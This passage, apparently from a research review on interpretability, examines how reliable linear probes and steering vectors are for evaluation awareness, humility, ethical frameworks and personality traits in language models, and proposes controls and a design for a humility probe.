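Noël also divided up the variance of the directions. About 27% was common to all the framings, 40% was specific to the evaluation framing and 32% to the ordinary-use framing. These shares account for the cosine of 0.37. Each of the 36 pairs has 35 others to compare with, of which five share its evaluation framing and five share its ordinary-use framing. If the directions have similar lengths, the average cosine should be

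$$0.273 + \frac{5 \times 0.399 + 5 \times 0.315}{35} \approx 0.375$$

So the average includes some pairs of directions that share a framing. Two directions with no framing in common should have a cosine of only about 0.27. That is still much higher than the cosine of two random directions, so the framings do share something, which could be evaluation awareness or vocabulary common to all six evaluation framings.

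### Test scores by framing

Noël tested the directions on 400 prompts from an existing benchmark, where artificial multiple-choice questions count as tests and real user requests count as ordinary use. The score was the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 across layers, so a direction that ranked the prompts backwards could score as well as one that ranked them correctly.

The table gives the scores of four Qwen2.5 models. Every row uses the supervised trial as the evaluation framing, and only the ordinary-use framing changes. The last column gives the correlation between the score and the log of the parameter count.

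| Ordinary-use framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent midway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Application's back end | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using the first framing would have concluded that larger models are more aware of tests, while one using the third would have concluded the opposite. Across all 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Chaudhary and colleagues had reported a positive correlation of 0.60 across 15 models, and Manek had reported a negative relationship. Both results fall within the range these framings produce.

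Four models are very few for a correlation, and noise alone would often produce both positive and negative trends. Noël therefore split the test prompts in half 20 times and computed each framing's trend on each half. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a standard correction for the smaller samples. So the framing determines the trend among these four models, but this doesn't show that a fifth model would fit the same trend. Two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, also showed trends of both signs depending on the framing.

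### More framings or more test prompts

Only 0.8% of the variance in the Qwen2.5 scores came from differences between the models. Much more came from the interaction between model and framing, meaning that the order of the models changed with the framing. In the table, the 0.5B model ranks first with the private chat and third with the application's back end. Thousands of extra test prompts would make both rankings more precise, but the rankings would still differ.

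Noël expresses this with a reliability coefficient from psychological testing. For $k$ framings and $n$ blocks of test prompts, it is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{mf}^2}{k} + \dfrac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n} + \dfrac{\sigma_{r}^2}{kn}}$$

Here $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{mf}^2$ is the model-framing interaction, $\sigma_{mi}^2$ is the model-prompt interaction, and $\sigma_r^2$ is the remaining variance. A value of 1 means that repeating the experiment with new framings and test prompts would rank the models the same way, and 0.80 is a common standard. Extra test prompts shrink only the last two terms of the denominator, but in Qwen2.5, $\sigma_{mf}^2$ was 13 times as large as $\sigma_{mi}^2$. With one framing, the coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. Extra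 test prompts do become useful once there are enough framings, because the model-prompt interaction then limits the coefficient.

The recommendation of about nine framings depends on the generous assumption that the models really differ as much as their published scores do. Those scores spread over 0.102, but the averages over all framings spread over only 0.023. In OLMo-2, where the models differed more, the same formula gave ten framings without that assumption. An analysis that treats the two kinds of framing separately gave 56 evaluation framings, so nine or ten is best treated as a minimum.

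Small choices in the software also affected the results. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure, all consistent with one published description, that differed in details such as which layers counted and whether blank tokens entered the average. When the analysis included the choice of version, that choice accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source. At one point in the project, changing the invisible characters that end each line reversed the sign of a main result.

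The 0.8% figure isn't a general law, since it comes from four models in one family, and the models' share was 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2. Noël also wrote the framings to be varied, and more similar framings would presumably have shown less disagreement. But interaction with the framing outweighed the differences between models in all three families, so the qualitative conclusion is fairly secure.

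### A direction without content

To interpret a score, one also needs to know how well a meaningless direction would do on the same test. Noël built such directions from Manek's contrast set, which has 204 pairs of prompts that differ in the answer letter. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the hidden states of pair $i$, the published direction is the average of $a_i - b_i$. The control flips the sign of each difference at random:

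$$d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i = \pm 1$$

This control keeps the prompts, averaging and layer the same but reverses half the pairs on average, so the resulting direction is meaningless. It was run on four models, each with the two prompt layouts in Manek's published code. Across these eight cases, the meaningless directions reached 70 to 116% of the published scores. The published score was more than two standard deviations above the control in only three cases, and never with both layouts for the same model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score of 0.190 was below the control averages for both layouts, 0.220 and 0.203.

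The test prompts explain much of this. A classifier that saw only which words each prompt contained, with no access to a language model, separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. Words like "choice" gave away the multiple-choice questions, and words like "write" gave away the user requests. When two groups of texts differ this much, their hidden states differ along many directions at once, and an arbitrary direction is likely to pick up some of the difference. If $\delta$ is the difference between the group averages and $\Sigma$ the covariance within the groups, a random direction separates them by $d'$ standard deviations, where on average

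$$d'^2 \approx \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance over all coordinates. For these models, the formula predicts an AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, and the measured average was 0.599. Taking the best of 24 to 36 layers raises it further. A reader who compares a published AUROC of 0.69 with 0.5 will therefore be far too impressed. Cadile's random directions for empathy probably benefited from the same effect.

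Noël repeated the test with refusal, using harmful and harmless instructions. Across 11 combinations of model and concept, covering both refusal and evaluation awareness, only three real directions beat the meaningless ones by two standard deviations. The refusal results are hard to interpret because the control AUROCs were high and the real directions' were close to 1.0, which left little room for a difference. Word counts alone again separated the two classes, with an AUROC of 0.993, so the refusal test set is also easy.

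None of this shows that models can't tell when someone is testing them, and Noël makes no claim either way. One published result held up fairly well. The correlation that Chaudhary and colleagues found fell only from 0.60 to 0.56 after a correction for choosing the best layer, although their data did not allow the stronger test with meaningless directions.

### From evaluation awareness to traits

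Evaluation awareness concerns the model's situation and is not a virtue or disposition, but contrast sets for traits work in the same way. The earlier experiments on empathy and confidence don't show how much the direction would change if someone rewrote the prompts. The figure of 0.37 may not carry over to trait studies, since many of them record hidden states during the response, where the instruction has only an indirect influence.

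Some direct evidence for traits comes from larger models. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in OLMo-3-7B, and repeated the analysis on Apertus-8B. They used five phrasings of each instruction and tested the vectors on separate prompts. When they elicited the same trait through a description, a dialogue or a narrative, the vectors had cosines below 0.5 with each other, but all of them could steer the model. Random directions and directions from shuffled labels had almost no effect. Braun similarly found that seven types of prompt gave clearly different directions for the same behaviour in Llama 2 7B Chat, and that these directions steered the model about equally well.

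These results are compatible if each vector combines the trait with something specific to its wording. Suppose two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.5 and share only the trait, in equal amounts. Each then has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ with the trait direction. If the wording parts don't affect the behaviour, both vectors steer 71% as strongly as the pure trait direction, although they are 60 degrees apart. The wording part affects probes more, because it raises the score of any text that resembles the original prompts. Steering can therefore still work when two versions of a direction have a low cosine, but comparisons of their probe scores may be unreliable.

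### Giving the model another persona

Trait vectors also depend on the character the model is playing. Researchers normally compute them while the model is acting as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, reports that the vector for the same trait, such as assertiveness, changed when the experimenters prompted the model to adopt other personas. The changes followed a consistent pattern across traits and personas. Where the vectors differed more, steering had different effects and the probes differed in how well they worked.

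This matters because models don't always stay in their default role. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that they can drift away from it in some kinds of ordinary conversation, without anyone trying to make them. A humility probe fitted to a polite assistant might fail just when the model starts to behave unusually. Some directions may be less sensitive to the model's role. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a direction for preferences that different personas largely share in bigger models.

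### A design for a humility probe

These controls can be built into an experiment from the start. The main difficulty with humility is that the obvious contrast, hedged against assertive answers, measures tone. A humble model's tone depends on whether its answer is likely to be right, so the contrast has to involve both tone and correctness:

| | Hedged answer | Assertive answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer is right | not humble | humble |
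| The model's answer is wrong | humble | not humble |

With equal numbers in the four cells, half of the answers in each class are hedged and half are wrong. Suppose that being wrong adds a vector $D$ to the hidden state, hedging adds $T$, and a match between tone and correctness adds $M$. The average humble state is then a common baseline plus $D/2 + T/2 + M$, and the average of the others is the same baseline plus $D/2 + T/2$, so the means differ by exactly $M$. If the model represents tone and difficulty separately and nothing more, $M$ is zero and the probe should score at chance. The four cells are then the corners of a parallelogram, with each class at a pair of opposite corners, and no flat boundary can separate the two pairs.

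The researcher asks a small model several hundred factual questions, a few times each, and keeps 50 that it always answers correctly and 50 that it always gets wrong. The two groups should be similar in subject and length, and neither should mention recent dates, because Kazei's results suggest that they trigger refusals in Qwen.

The model answers each of 100 questions under ten pairs of instructions. One instruction in each pair asks it to sound sure and the other asks it to sound unsure, which gives 2,000 responses. Every question and every pair of instructions appears equally often in both classes, so neither can be used to predict the label. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) uses five pairs of instructions, 40 questions that don't name the trait and two repeats, which gives 800 responses per trait. A second language model scores each response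 from 0 to 100 for the trait, and only pairs whose scores differ by at least 50 points are kept. The same filter would work here with a score for hedging. The researcher should also drop a pair if only one of its answers is correct.

**Length and tone.** Hedged answers tend to be longer, but balancing the cells removes most of the difference. Researchers can check for remaining clues by training a simple classifier on only the words and length of each response. If it scores well above 0.5 on held-out questions, the words or length still predict the label, and the researcher should find and remove the clue before looking at any hidden states.

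**The direction.** At one layer, the researcher averages the hidden states over each response and computes a separate mean difference for each pair of instructions. It is safer to choose the layer in advance, since in Noël's data a new sample of items typically moved the best layer across about a quarter of the model. The cosines between the ten directions show how much the wording matters. If they averaged 0.27, as the evaluation framings without overlap seem to have done, then the average of all ten would have a cosine of about 0.79 with the average from ten new pairs:

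$$\frac{10 \times 0.27}{1 + 9 \times 0.27} \approx 0.79$$

As a control, the researcher flips the sign of each question's contribution at random, recomputes the direction, and repeats this 200 times. On the final test, the real direction should score at least two standard deviations above the average of the control directions and reach a minimum set in advance, such as Sadasivan's 0.63.

**Fresh questions.** The final test uses questions from another source and no instructions about tone. Separate judges mark whether each answer is right and whether it is hedged. The test needs to be large because wrong, hedged answers may be rare. On Sadasivan's cooking questions, they made up only 4 of Gemma's 100 answers. At that rate, 2,500 questions would yield about 100 of them. Adding 100 answers from each of the other three combinations would give 200 humble answers and 200 others, and the standard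 error of an AUROC near 0.5 would be about 0.03. If the combinations were not balanced, nearly all the answers would be assertive, and a probe that detected only correctness would appear to detect humility very well.

**Other personas.** Finally, the researcher repeats the test while the model plays, for example, a tutor and a salesman, without refitting the probe.

A probe that passed all these controls would show that the model represents whether its tone suits its knowledge, but not that steering along the probe's direction could change its behaviour. If the probe failed, the model might still have separate signals for likely errors and for tone. An engineer could then use the first to decide when to steer the second, as Sadeghi and Becker did with "I don't know".

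## Whether different virtues have distinct directions

A humility probe could pass every control in the previous section and still give high scores to answers that show curiosity. Nearly all the AUROCs so far measure how well a probe separates a trait from its absence, not from other traits. An engineer who wants to make a model humbler without making it less persistent needs directions that separate those two traits.

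### Perfect probes that point the same way

The usual measure of how alike two directions are is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

Suppose a model's hidden states have three uncorrelated coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1 within every class. The first rises when an answer sounds thoughtful, the second only when it is humble, and the third only when it is curious. Humble answers differ from plain ones by (10, 1, 0) on average, and curious answers by (10, 0, 1). Used as a probe, each mean difference separates its own trait from plain answers by about ten standard deviations, with an AUROC of practically 1.0. But the cosine between the two probes is 100/101, or 0.99. If we use the humility probe to separate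 humble answers from curious ones, the separation falls to a tenth of a standard deviation and the AUROC to 0.53.

This imaginary model does represent the two virtues differently, since a probe along (0, 1, −1) would separate humble answers from curious ones with an AUROC of 0.84. Comparing each virtue with plain answers obscures the difference because the two virtues have so much in common.

Orthogonalisation is the standard way to remove the overlap. It subtracts from one direction its component along the other:

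$$v' = v - \frac{v \cdot u}{u \cdot u}\, u$$

This turns the curiosity direction into roughly (0.10, −0.99, 1), which is perpendicular to the humility direction. But steering along this new direction would reduce humility about as much as it increased curiosity. The new direction is also a seventh as long as the original, so scaling it back up would multiply any errors in the estimate by seven.

The formula leaves the humility direction unchanged, so the result depends on which trait comes first. A symmetric version adjusts both directions equally. In the example, the new humility direction is perpendicular to the new curiosity direction, but its cosine with the original curiosity direction is 0.66, so steering along it would still push the model strongly towards curiosity as originally measured.

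A direction with a cosine of zero to the original can still affect the same behaviour, because the effect of a small push depends on its overlap with the behaviour's gradient $g$. If $g = (1, 1)$, equal small pushes along the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) change the behaviour by the same amount.

### Vectors for rival ethical theories

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, tested whether a steering vector controls the framework it is named after or something that competing frameworks share. They chose two theories of right action: Kantian deontology, which judges an act by whether it follows the right kind of rule, and act utilitarianism, which judges it by how much good it does for everyone affected. Followers of the two theories disagree when a lie would save a life, but both might refuse to deceive a friend, the Kantian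 because deception treats a person merely as a means and the utilitarian because the lie would do more harm than good.

The models were Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. Xu and Sun recorded the hidden state at layer 20 on 64 moral dilemmas, both under a neutral instruction to decide and give reasons and under an instruction to apply one of the frameworks. They turned the differences between the hidden states into vectors in three ways, including the mean difference and the weights of a logistic classifier. They then used the vectors to steer the models on new dilemmas.

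A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored every response on both frameworks. For each framework, it gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for the standard the response used, how the response applied that standard to the case, and how well this supported the conclusion. The total divided by six gives a score $Y$ between 0 and 1. A response can score highly on both frameworks, so a vector that only makes the model moralise more will raise both scores.

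The key measure, specificity, compares each vector with its rival on the same score:

$$\text{specificity} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[Y_K(v_K) - Y_K(v_U)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[Y_U(v_U) - Y_U(v_K)\big]$$

Here $Y_K(v_U)$ is the Kantian score under the utilitarian vector, and so on. If the vectors have the same effect, specificity is zero. A random vector would be a weaker control because, unlike both framework vectors, it does not push the model towards ethical reasoning in general. Xu and Sun set 1/12, or about 0.08, as the smallest useful value.

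For comparison, they did the same with an optimistic and a pessimistic tone. The table gives the specificity of the instructions and the vectors. A vector's "natural length" is the length of the average change that the instruction produces in the hidden state.

| Model | Framework instructions | Framework vectors, small dose | Framework vectors, twice natural length | Tone instructions | Tone vectors, twice natural length |
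|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| OLMo | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Qwen | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

In one dilemma, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow school policy or falsify evidence. OLMo's ordinary answer scored 0.83 on both the Kantian and utilitarian frameworks. An instruction to reason as a Kantian changed the scores to 1.00 and 0.00, respectively. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors each left both scores at 0.83.

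The small doses are a weak test of whether the vectors differ, because steering hardly changed either score and so left little room for a difference. The largest of these doses was between a sixth and a half of the natural length. At the larger dose, which is a better test, both framework vectors moved the scores the same way, and only OLMo's pair exceeded 1/12. Both of OLMo's vectors lowered the utilitarian score, the Kantian vector by more, and response quality fell below the limit that Xu and Sun had set. Each tone vector moved the model towards its own tone.

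Most of the difference comes from how similar the vectors in each pair are. The two framework vectors had a cosine of 0.85 to 0.90, and the two tone vectors had a cosine of 0.2 to 0.5. Any two vectors can be written as a shared part plus or minus a specific part, $v_K = s + d$ and $v_U = s - d$. If they have equal lengths and a cosine of $c$, the specific part makes up $(1-c)/2$ of the squared length, which is 5% when $c$ is 0.90. A small push along either vector therefore achieves $\sqrt{(1-c)/2}$ times the specificity of an equal push along $d$ alone. That factor is 0.22 for a cosine of 0.90 and 0.57 for a cosine of 0.35.

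The part the two vectors shared resembled the change produced by telling the model to apply an ethical framework without naming one. Both vectors therefore mostly encoded a general instruction to reason from an ethical theory, and little about which theory to use.

The models can certainly distinguish the frameworks, since the instructions worked almost perfectly, but the evidence for a usable direction between the frameworks is shaky. Steering along $d$ alone at four times its natural length recovered 19 to 43% of the instructions' effect, compared with at most 13% for a random direction. However, a second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scored some of these effects at or below zero. Both judges' scores showed that the framework vectors were interchangeable at small doses, but their Kantian scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.34.

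Optimism and pessimism are also opposites, so they are easier to separate than two theories that often agree. Humility and curiosity probably overlap, as the theories do. If an experimenter builds a humility vector by contrasting "be humble" with a neutral instruction, much of it may encode a request to display some good quality. To test this, the experimenter could build a curiosity vector the same way, score every response for both traits, and check whether the humility vector raises humility more than the curiosity vector does.

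### Spill-over between personality traits

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) measured how steering a model on one Big Five personality trait affects the other four. They used two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. They computed a direction for each trait from texts labelled high or low on it, steered the models towards and away from the trait, and interviewed them with a standard personality questionnaire. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. The effect of steering is the rating after steering towards the trait minus the rating after steering away, so it can't exceed 4.

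The paper describes the overlap between the original directions as substantial. Symmetric orthogonalisation removed it by making all five directions mutually perpendicular. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Trait steered | Effect on that trait | Largest effect on another trait | Effect on that trait, perpendicular directions | Largest effect on another trait, perpendicular directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
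| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

Before orthogonalisation, which makes the directions perpendicular, the intended effect and the largest side effect both averaged 3.1 points. The vector for openness changed neuroticism more than it changed openness. After orthogonalisation, the intended effect stayed at 3.1 and the largest side effect fell only to 2.9. In Ministral, the largest side effect fell from 2.6 to 2.2. It shrank in seven of the ten cases across both models, so orthogonalisation helped a little but did not come close to isolating the traits.

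Bhandari and colleagues conclude that directions with no geometric overlap can still have overlapping effects. This is true, but their experiment doesn't demonstrate it cleanly. The symmetric method makes the new directions perpendicular to one another, but each still overlaps somewhat with the original directions of the other traits, as the humility example showed. The geometry therefore predicts some of the spill-over. A stricter test would subtract from one trait's direction everything that lies along the original directions of the other four.

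The judge may also have contributed to the overlap. The side effects mostly pair one desirable change with another, with openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness rising together while neuroticism falls. Bhandari and colleagues interpret this as movement along a broad social axis in the model. The judge might also give a generally good answer favorable scores on every trait, and only human ratings or more specific questions could separate these explanations. The traits themselves may add to the overlap, because each one averages over dissimilar questionnaire items, as *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* points out.

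The perpendicular directions seemed to make the text less fluent. When the experimenters steered Llama towards openness with the perpendicular direction, the text's fluency rating was about 4.4 out of 5, compared with 5.0 for the original direction. But the 5.0 comes from an earlier experiment, and a milder adjustment that left some overlap gave a lower rating, 4.1. If removing the overlap reduced fluency, making the directions fully perpendicular should have reduced it more.

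Overlap also causes problems when engineers want a model to show several traits at once. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) report in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* that adding trait vectors together fails because the vectors interfere. Their method orthogonalises the vectors so that engineers can combine them. Orthogonalising could well help with combinations even if, as in the Big Five experiment, it can't make a single vector affect only one trait.

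### Moral foundations

Some traits do seem to be further apart than others. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using the five concerns that moral foundations theory in psychology treats as the basis of moral judgement: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they computed a direction as the mean difference between about 200 one-sentence scenarios in which someone violates it and scenarios that only break a social convention. They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern.

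The test is demanding because it uses a new source, and the scores were modest. In the seven models without instruction tuning, median AUROC across the five concerns ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority, although Yu and colleagues describe the five directions as highly separable. These scores are inflated because they come from the layer that separated the same posts best.

Posts about loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, at most 0.27 standard deviations apart, while posts about sanctity stood apart in 12. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, for example, sanctity and authority were 0.82 standard deviations apart, and loyalty and authority were 0.07 apart. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, these distances correspond to AUROCs of about 0.72 and 0.52.

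The theory groups care with fairness, and loyalty with authority and sanctity. But in 12 of the models, fairness was closer to authority than to care. Yu and colleagues suggest that training rewards compliance, which could make fairness, loyalty and authority more similar. So five concepts from psychology may correspond to about three groups in a language model, and Sadasivan's seven dispositions could also form fewer groups.

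A single direction for care adds together more specific features. Yu and colleagues found these in Llama 3.1 8B using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The features closest to the care direction included some for physical suffering and others for emotional distress.

Steering along the directions changed the models' answers to a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the score for the target concern rose steadily with steering strength. These results don't show that each direction affects only its own concern. A useful test, especially for loyalty and authority, would be to swap the two vectors and compare the scores, as Xu and Sun did with ethical theories.

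### Values in two small models

All the models in the last three experiments had at least 7 billion parameters. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used six models, including two small ones, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B. It covered ten values: patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety (having eaten enough) and rest.

The dataset for each value contained 800 short passages, half about the value and half unrelated. GPT-4o rated every word from 0 to 6 for how strongly it brought the value to mind. A linear probe then learned to predict these ratings from the model's activations. The passages about the value discussed it abstractly, but the tests included stories in which somebody acts on it. In one, children find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, but the story never mentions curiosity.

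Zhang and colleagues applied all ten probes to the texts for all ten values. In every model, matching probes and texts scored clearly higher on average than the closest mismatch, both for stories and for written reasoning about decisions. This is direct evidence that small models can have distinct directions for different values, and that the probes detect more than the value's name.

But the probes recognise values in texts, which, as earlier sections showed, may reveal little about a model's own conduct. The list also makes the task fairly easy, because texts about patriotism, satiety and rest share little vocabulary. Dispositions are harder to distinguish when they are similar, such as humility and self-checking, or persistence and deliberateness. An average over all ten values could look good even if the probes could barely tell a few similar values apart.

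Zhang and colleagues also used the probe directions for steering. When a model had no strong leaning about an event, steering it towards a value made it more likely to call the event relevant to that value and to choose the option that expressed it. Steering had no clear effect on abstract passages, where the models' judgements already leaned strongly one way. In one example, the model chooses between searching for hidden treasure and going home safely. Searching could express courage as easily as curiosity, so a shift towards searching would not show which of the two the steering had changed.

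Jeong's emotion vectors in SmolLM2 overlapped only partly, which also suggests that small models keep related states somewhat distinct. But emotions and values are quite different from habits such as admitting uncertainty. Testing whether those habits have distinct directions would require running the swap of rival vectors on a model of 1 to 4 billion parameters, with labels for what the model did.

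### Virtues without a fixed outward sign

Even if the directions were perfectly distinct, the nature of virtue would pose a deeper problem. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes a virtue of character as a settled state that aims at a mean between excess and deficiency. The mean depends on the circumstances, and finding it takes practical wisdom. A brave soldier may hold one position and retreat from another, while a rash one faces dangers not worth facing. Aristotle doesn't list humility as a virtue, but he discusses truthfulness about oneself, which lies between boasting and false modesty.

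In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle similarly distinguished dispositions that show themselves in nearly the same way every time, like a smoking habit, from those that show themselves in many different ways, like pride. He observed that Jane Austen had to describe how her heroine acted, spoke and felt in many different situations to show what kind of pride she had, because no single type of reaction would have captured it.

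In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) applies this way of thinking to language models, drawing on work on intellectual virtue by Zagzebski and by Roberts and Wood. On this view, humility means recognising one's limits and asserting only what one's evidence supports. A humble model would state an answer plainly when its confidence is above 90%, add a qualification between 60% and 80%, and put its doubts first below 60%. DeVilling also explains why calibrated confidence is not enough. A model that assigns 70% confidence to each of 50 answers and gets 35 right is perfectly calibrated, but if it writes "The answer is X" every time, users can't tell that it is unsure.

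Humility therefore calls for a hedge in one case and a flat assertion in another. Ordinary steering adds the same vector in both. Suppose the log-odds that a model hedges are

$$a + b\,D + \alpha\,(g \cdot v)$$

where $D$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The number $a$ is the model's general readiness to hedge, and $b$ is how much more readily it hedges when it is wrong. A humbler model has a larger $b$. If $g$ is about the same for every question, steering has the same effect as changing $a$. For Gemma, which was assertive in about 91% of its cooking answers whether right or wrong, $b$ is close to zero, so a fixed push would hardly make it humbler.

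A fixed push can still help if $b$ is positive. Suppose the log-odds of hedging are −6 for right answers and −4 for wrong ones. The model then hedges on 0.2% of its right answers and 1.8% of its wrong ones, a difference too small to be useful. A push that adds 5 to both raises these rates to 27% and 73%. The log-odds were already higher for wrong answers, and the push turned that into a large difference in rates. A push of 10 would raise the rates to 98% and nearly 100%, and the difference would almost disappear again. Sadeghi and Becker's steering towards "I don't know" may have worked like the smaller push, since it raised abstention far more on uncertain errors than on correct answers.

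A single direction can therefore sometimes improve a virtue, but only at some strengths, and the improvement depends on a judgement that the model already makes. Steering with a fixed direction should work best for traits that look much the same in every situation. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which covers 53 traits in two models, steering raised an 8-billion-parameter model's scores by 42 points for "hyperbolic" and 41 for "impolite", while its scores for "respectful" and "dependable" fell slightly. This may be because exaggerating more is a simple change, whereas being dependable means doing different things in different situations. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because the model may already have been so respectful that there was little left to add.

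Aristotle argues that nobody can fully have one virtue without practical wisdom, and that anyone who has practical wisdom has all the virtues. If a model had something like practical wisdom, the directions for its virtues might share a large component because the virtues all depend on it. A high cosine similarity between the directions wouldn't be enough to establish this, since Xu and Sun's vectors also shared a large component, which came from the form of the request.

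### Steering the judgement itself

A single direction might encode the judgement behind a behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. For example, there may be a direction for doubt, which later layers turn into a hedge or an assertion depending on the question. But adding a constant amount of this direction would increase doubt about every answer, including the correct ones. A useful direction would have to make the model's wording depend more strongly on doubt, which means increasing $b$.

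This can't be ruled out, because the later layers are not linear and the same push can have different effects on different hidden states. If it is true, the same vector at the same strength should increase hedging on wrong answers and reduce it on right ones. If hedging rises on both, even by different amounts, the vector may only have changed $a$. The equivalent test for courage would use some situations that call for going ahead and others that call for holding back, and the vector should make each response more common in the situations that call for it.

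Another reply is to adjust the steering to the situation. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) retrieves situations similar to the user's question and uses them to choose how to steer the model's personality. The situations come from a fixed set of 30 topics, which the paper acknowledges may be too coarse. Topics would be too coarse for humility, because a model may know who won one award in 1968 but not who won another.

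A rule for humility would need the model's own signal of likely error. Sadeghi and Becker's selective steering is a simple version, with a probe choosing the questions and a separate vector changing the answers. A smoother rule would exaggerate whatever doubt is already there:

$$h' = h + \beta\,\big[u \cdot (h - \bar{h})\big]\,u$$

Here $u$ is a unit vector in the direction for doubt, $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state, and $\beta$ sets the strength. A state with more doubt than average moves further towards doubt, and a state with less moves away from it.

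To support such a rule, an experimenter would have to show that it makes the model hedge more on wrong answers than on right ones, by a wider margin than a constant push that produces the same total hedging. The rule should also outperform the same rule with a random direction, work on questions from a new source, and keep working when the model plays another persona, since trait vectors can change with the role.

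It might fail even if the model has the right information, because that information may be spread across several tokens. Xu and Sun ran the model with a framework instruction and copied the hidden states of the prompt's last token, at every layer, into a run with the neutral instruction. The model then gave the same probabilities for the next word as under the framework instruction, but specificity over the whole response was at most 0.02. The model seems to keep using the words of the instruction as it generates the response, so changing one token's states was not enough.

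Among the small models discussed so far, Llama 3.2 3B looks like the best one to try the rule on, because it is the only one where Kazei's correctness probes worked on new sets of questions. Amplifying a signal that doesn't carry over to new questions would not make a model humbler.

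## Layer-by-layer comparisons of probing and steering

The layer where a probe works best may not be the best layer to steer. Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness probe scored about the same at layers 10 and 28 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, but steering worked at only one of them. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy would otherwise save a lot of work. To amplify doubt in Llama 3.2 3B, for example, a researcher could probe all 28 layers with one pass over a set of texts, while steering at every layer means generating and judging new responses each time.

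To find out how common this is, researchers train a probe at each layer and record its score on held-out examples. They also compute a steering vector at each layer, add it at that layer alone, and measure how much the behaviour changes. This gives one curve of probe scores and one of steering effects across the layers.

Different ways of comparing the curves can disagree. Suppose a probe's accuracy at five successive layers is 0.90, 0.95, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.97, and the steering effect is 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The curves have a positive correlation of 0.39, and their peaks are only two layers apart. Yet steering at the layer where the probe is most accurate would have no effect.

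### Reading the answer early

A language model predicts the next token by normalising its last hidden state and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the highest-scoring token is the most likely to come next. Hidden states have the same number of coordinates at every layer, so researchers can apply the same calculation to a hidden state from an earlier layer, a method called the logit lens.

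Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, uses the lens to predict where steering will work. The prompts all have a known one-token answer, such as "Thursday" after "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". The measure is the share of prompts for which the lens at layer $\ell$ ranks the correct token $t_i$ first:

$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_v \big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell^{(i)})\big)_v = t_i\right]$$

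It requires no training, so it can't overfit as a probe can.

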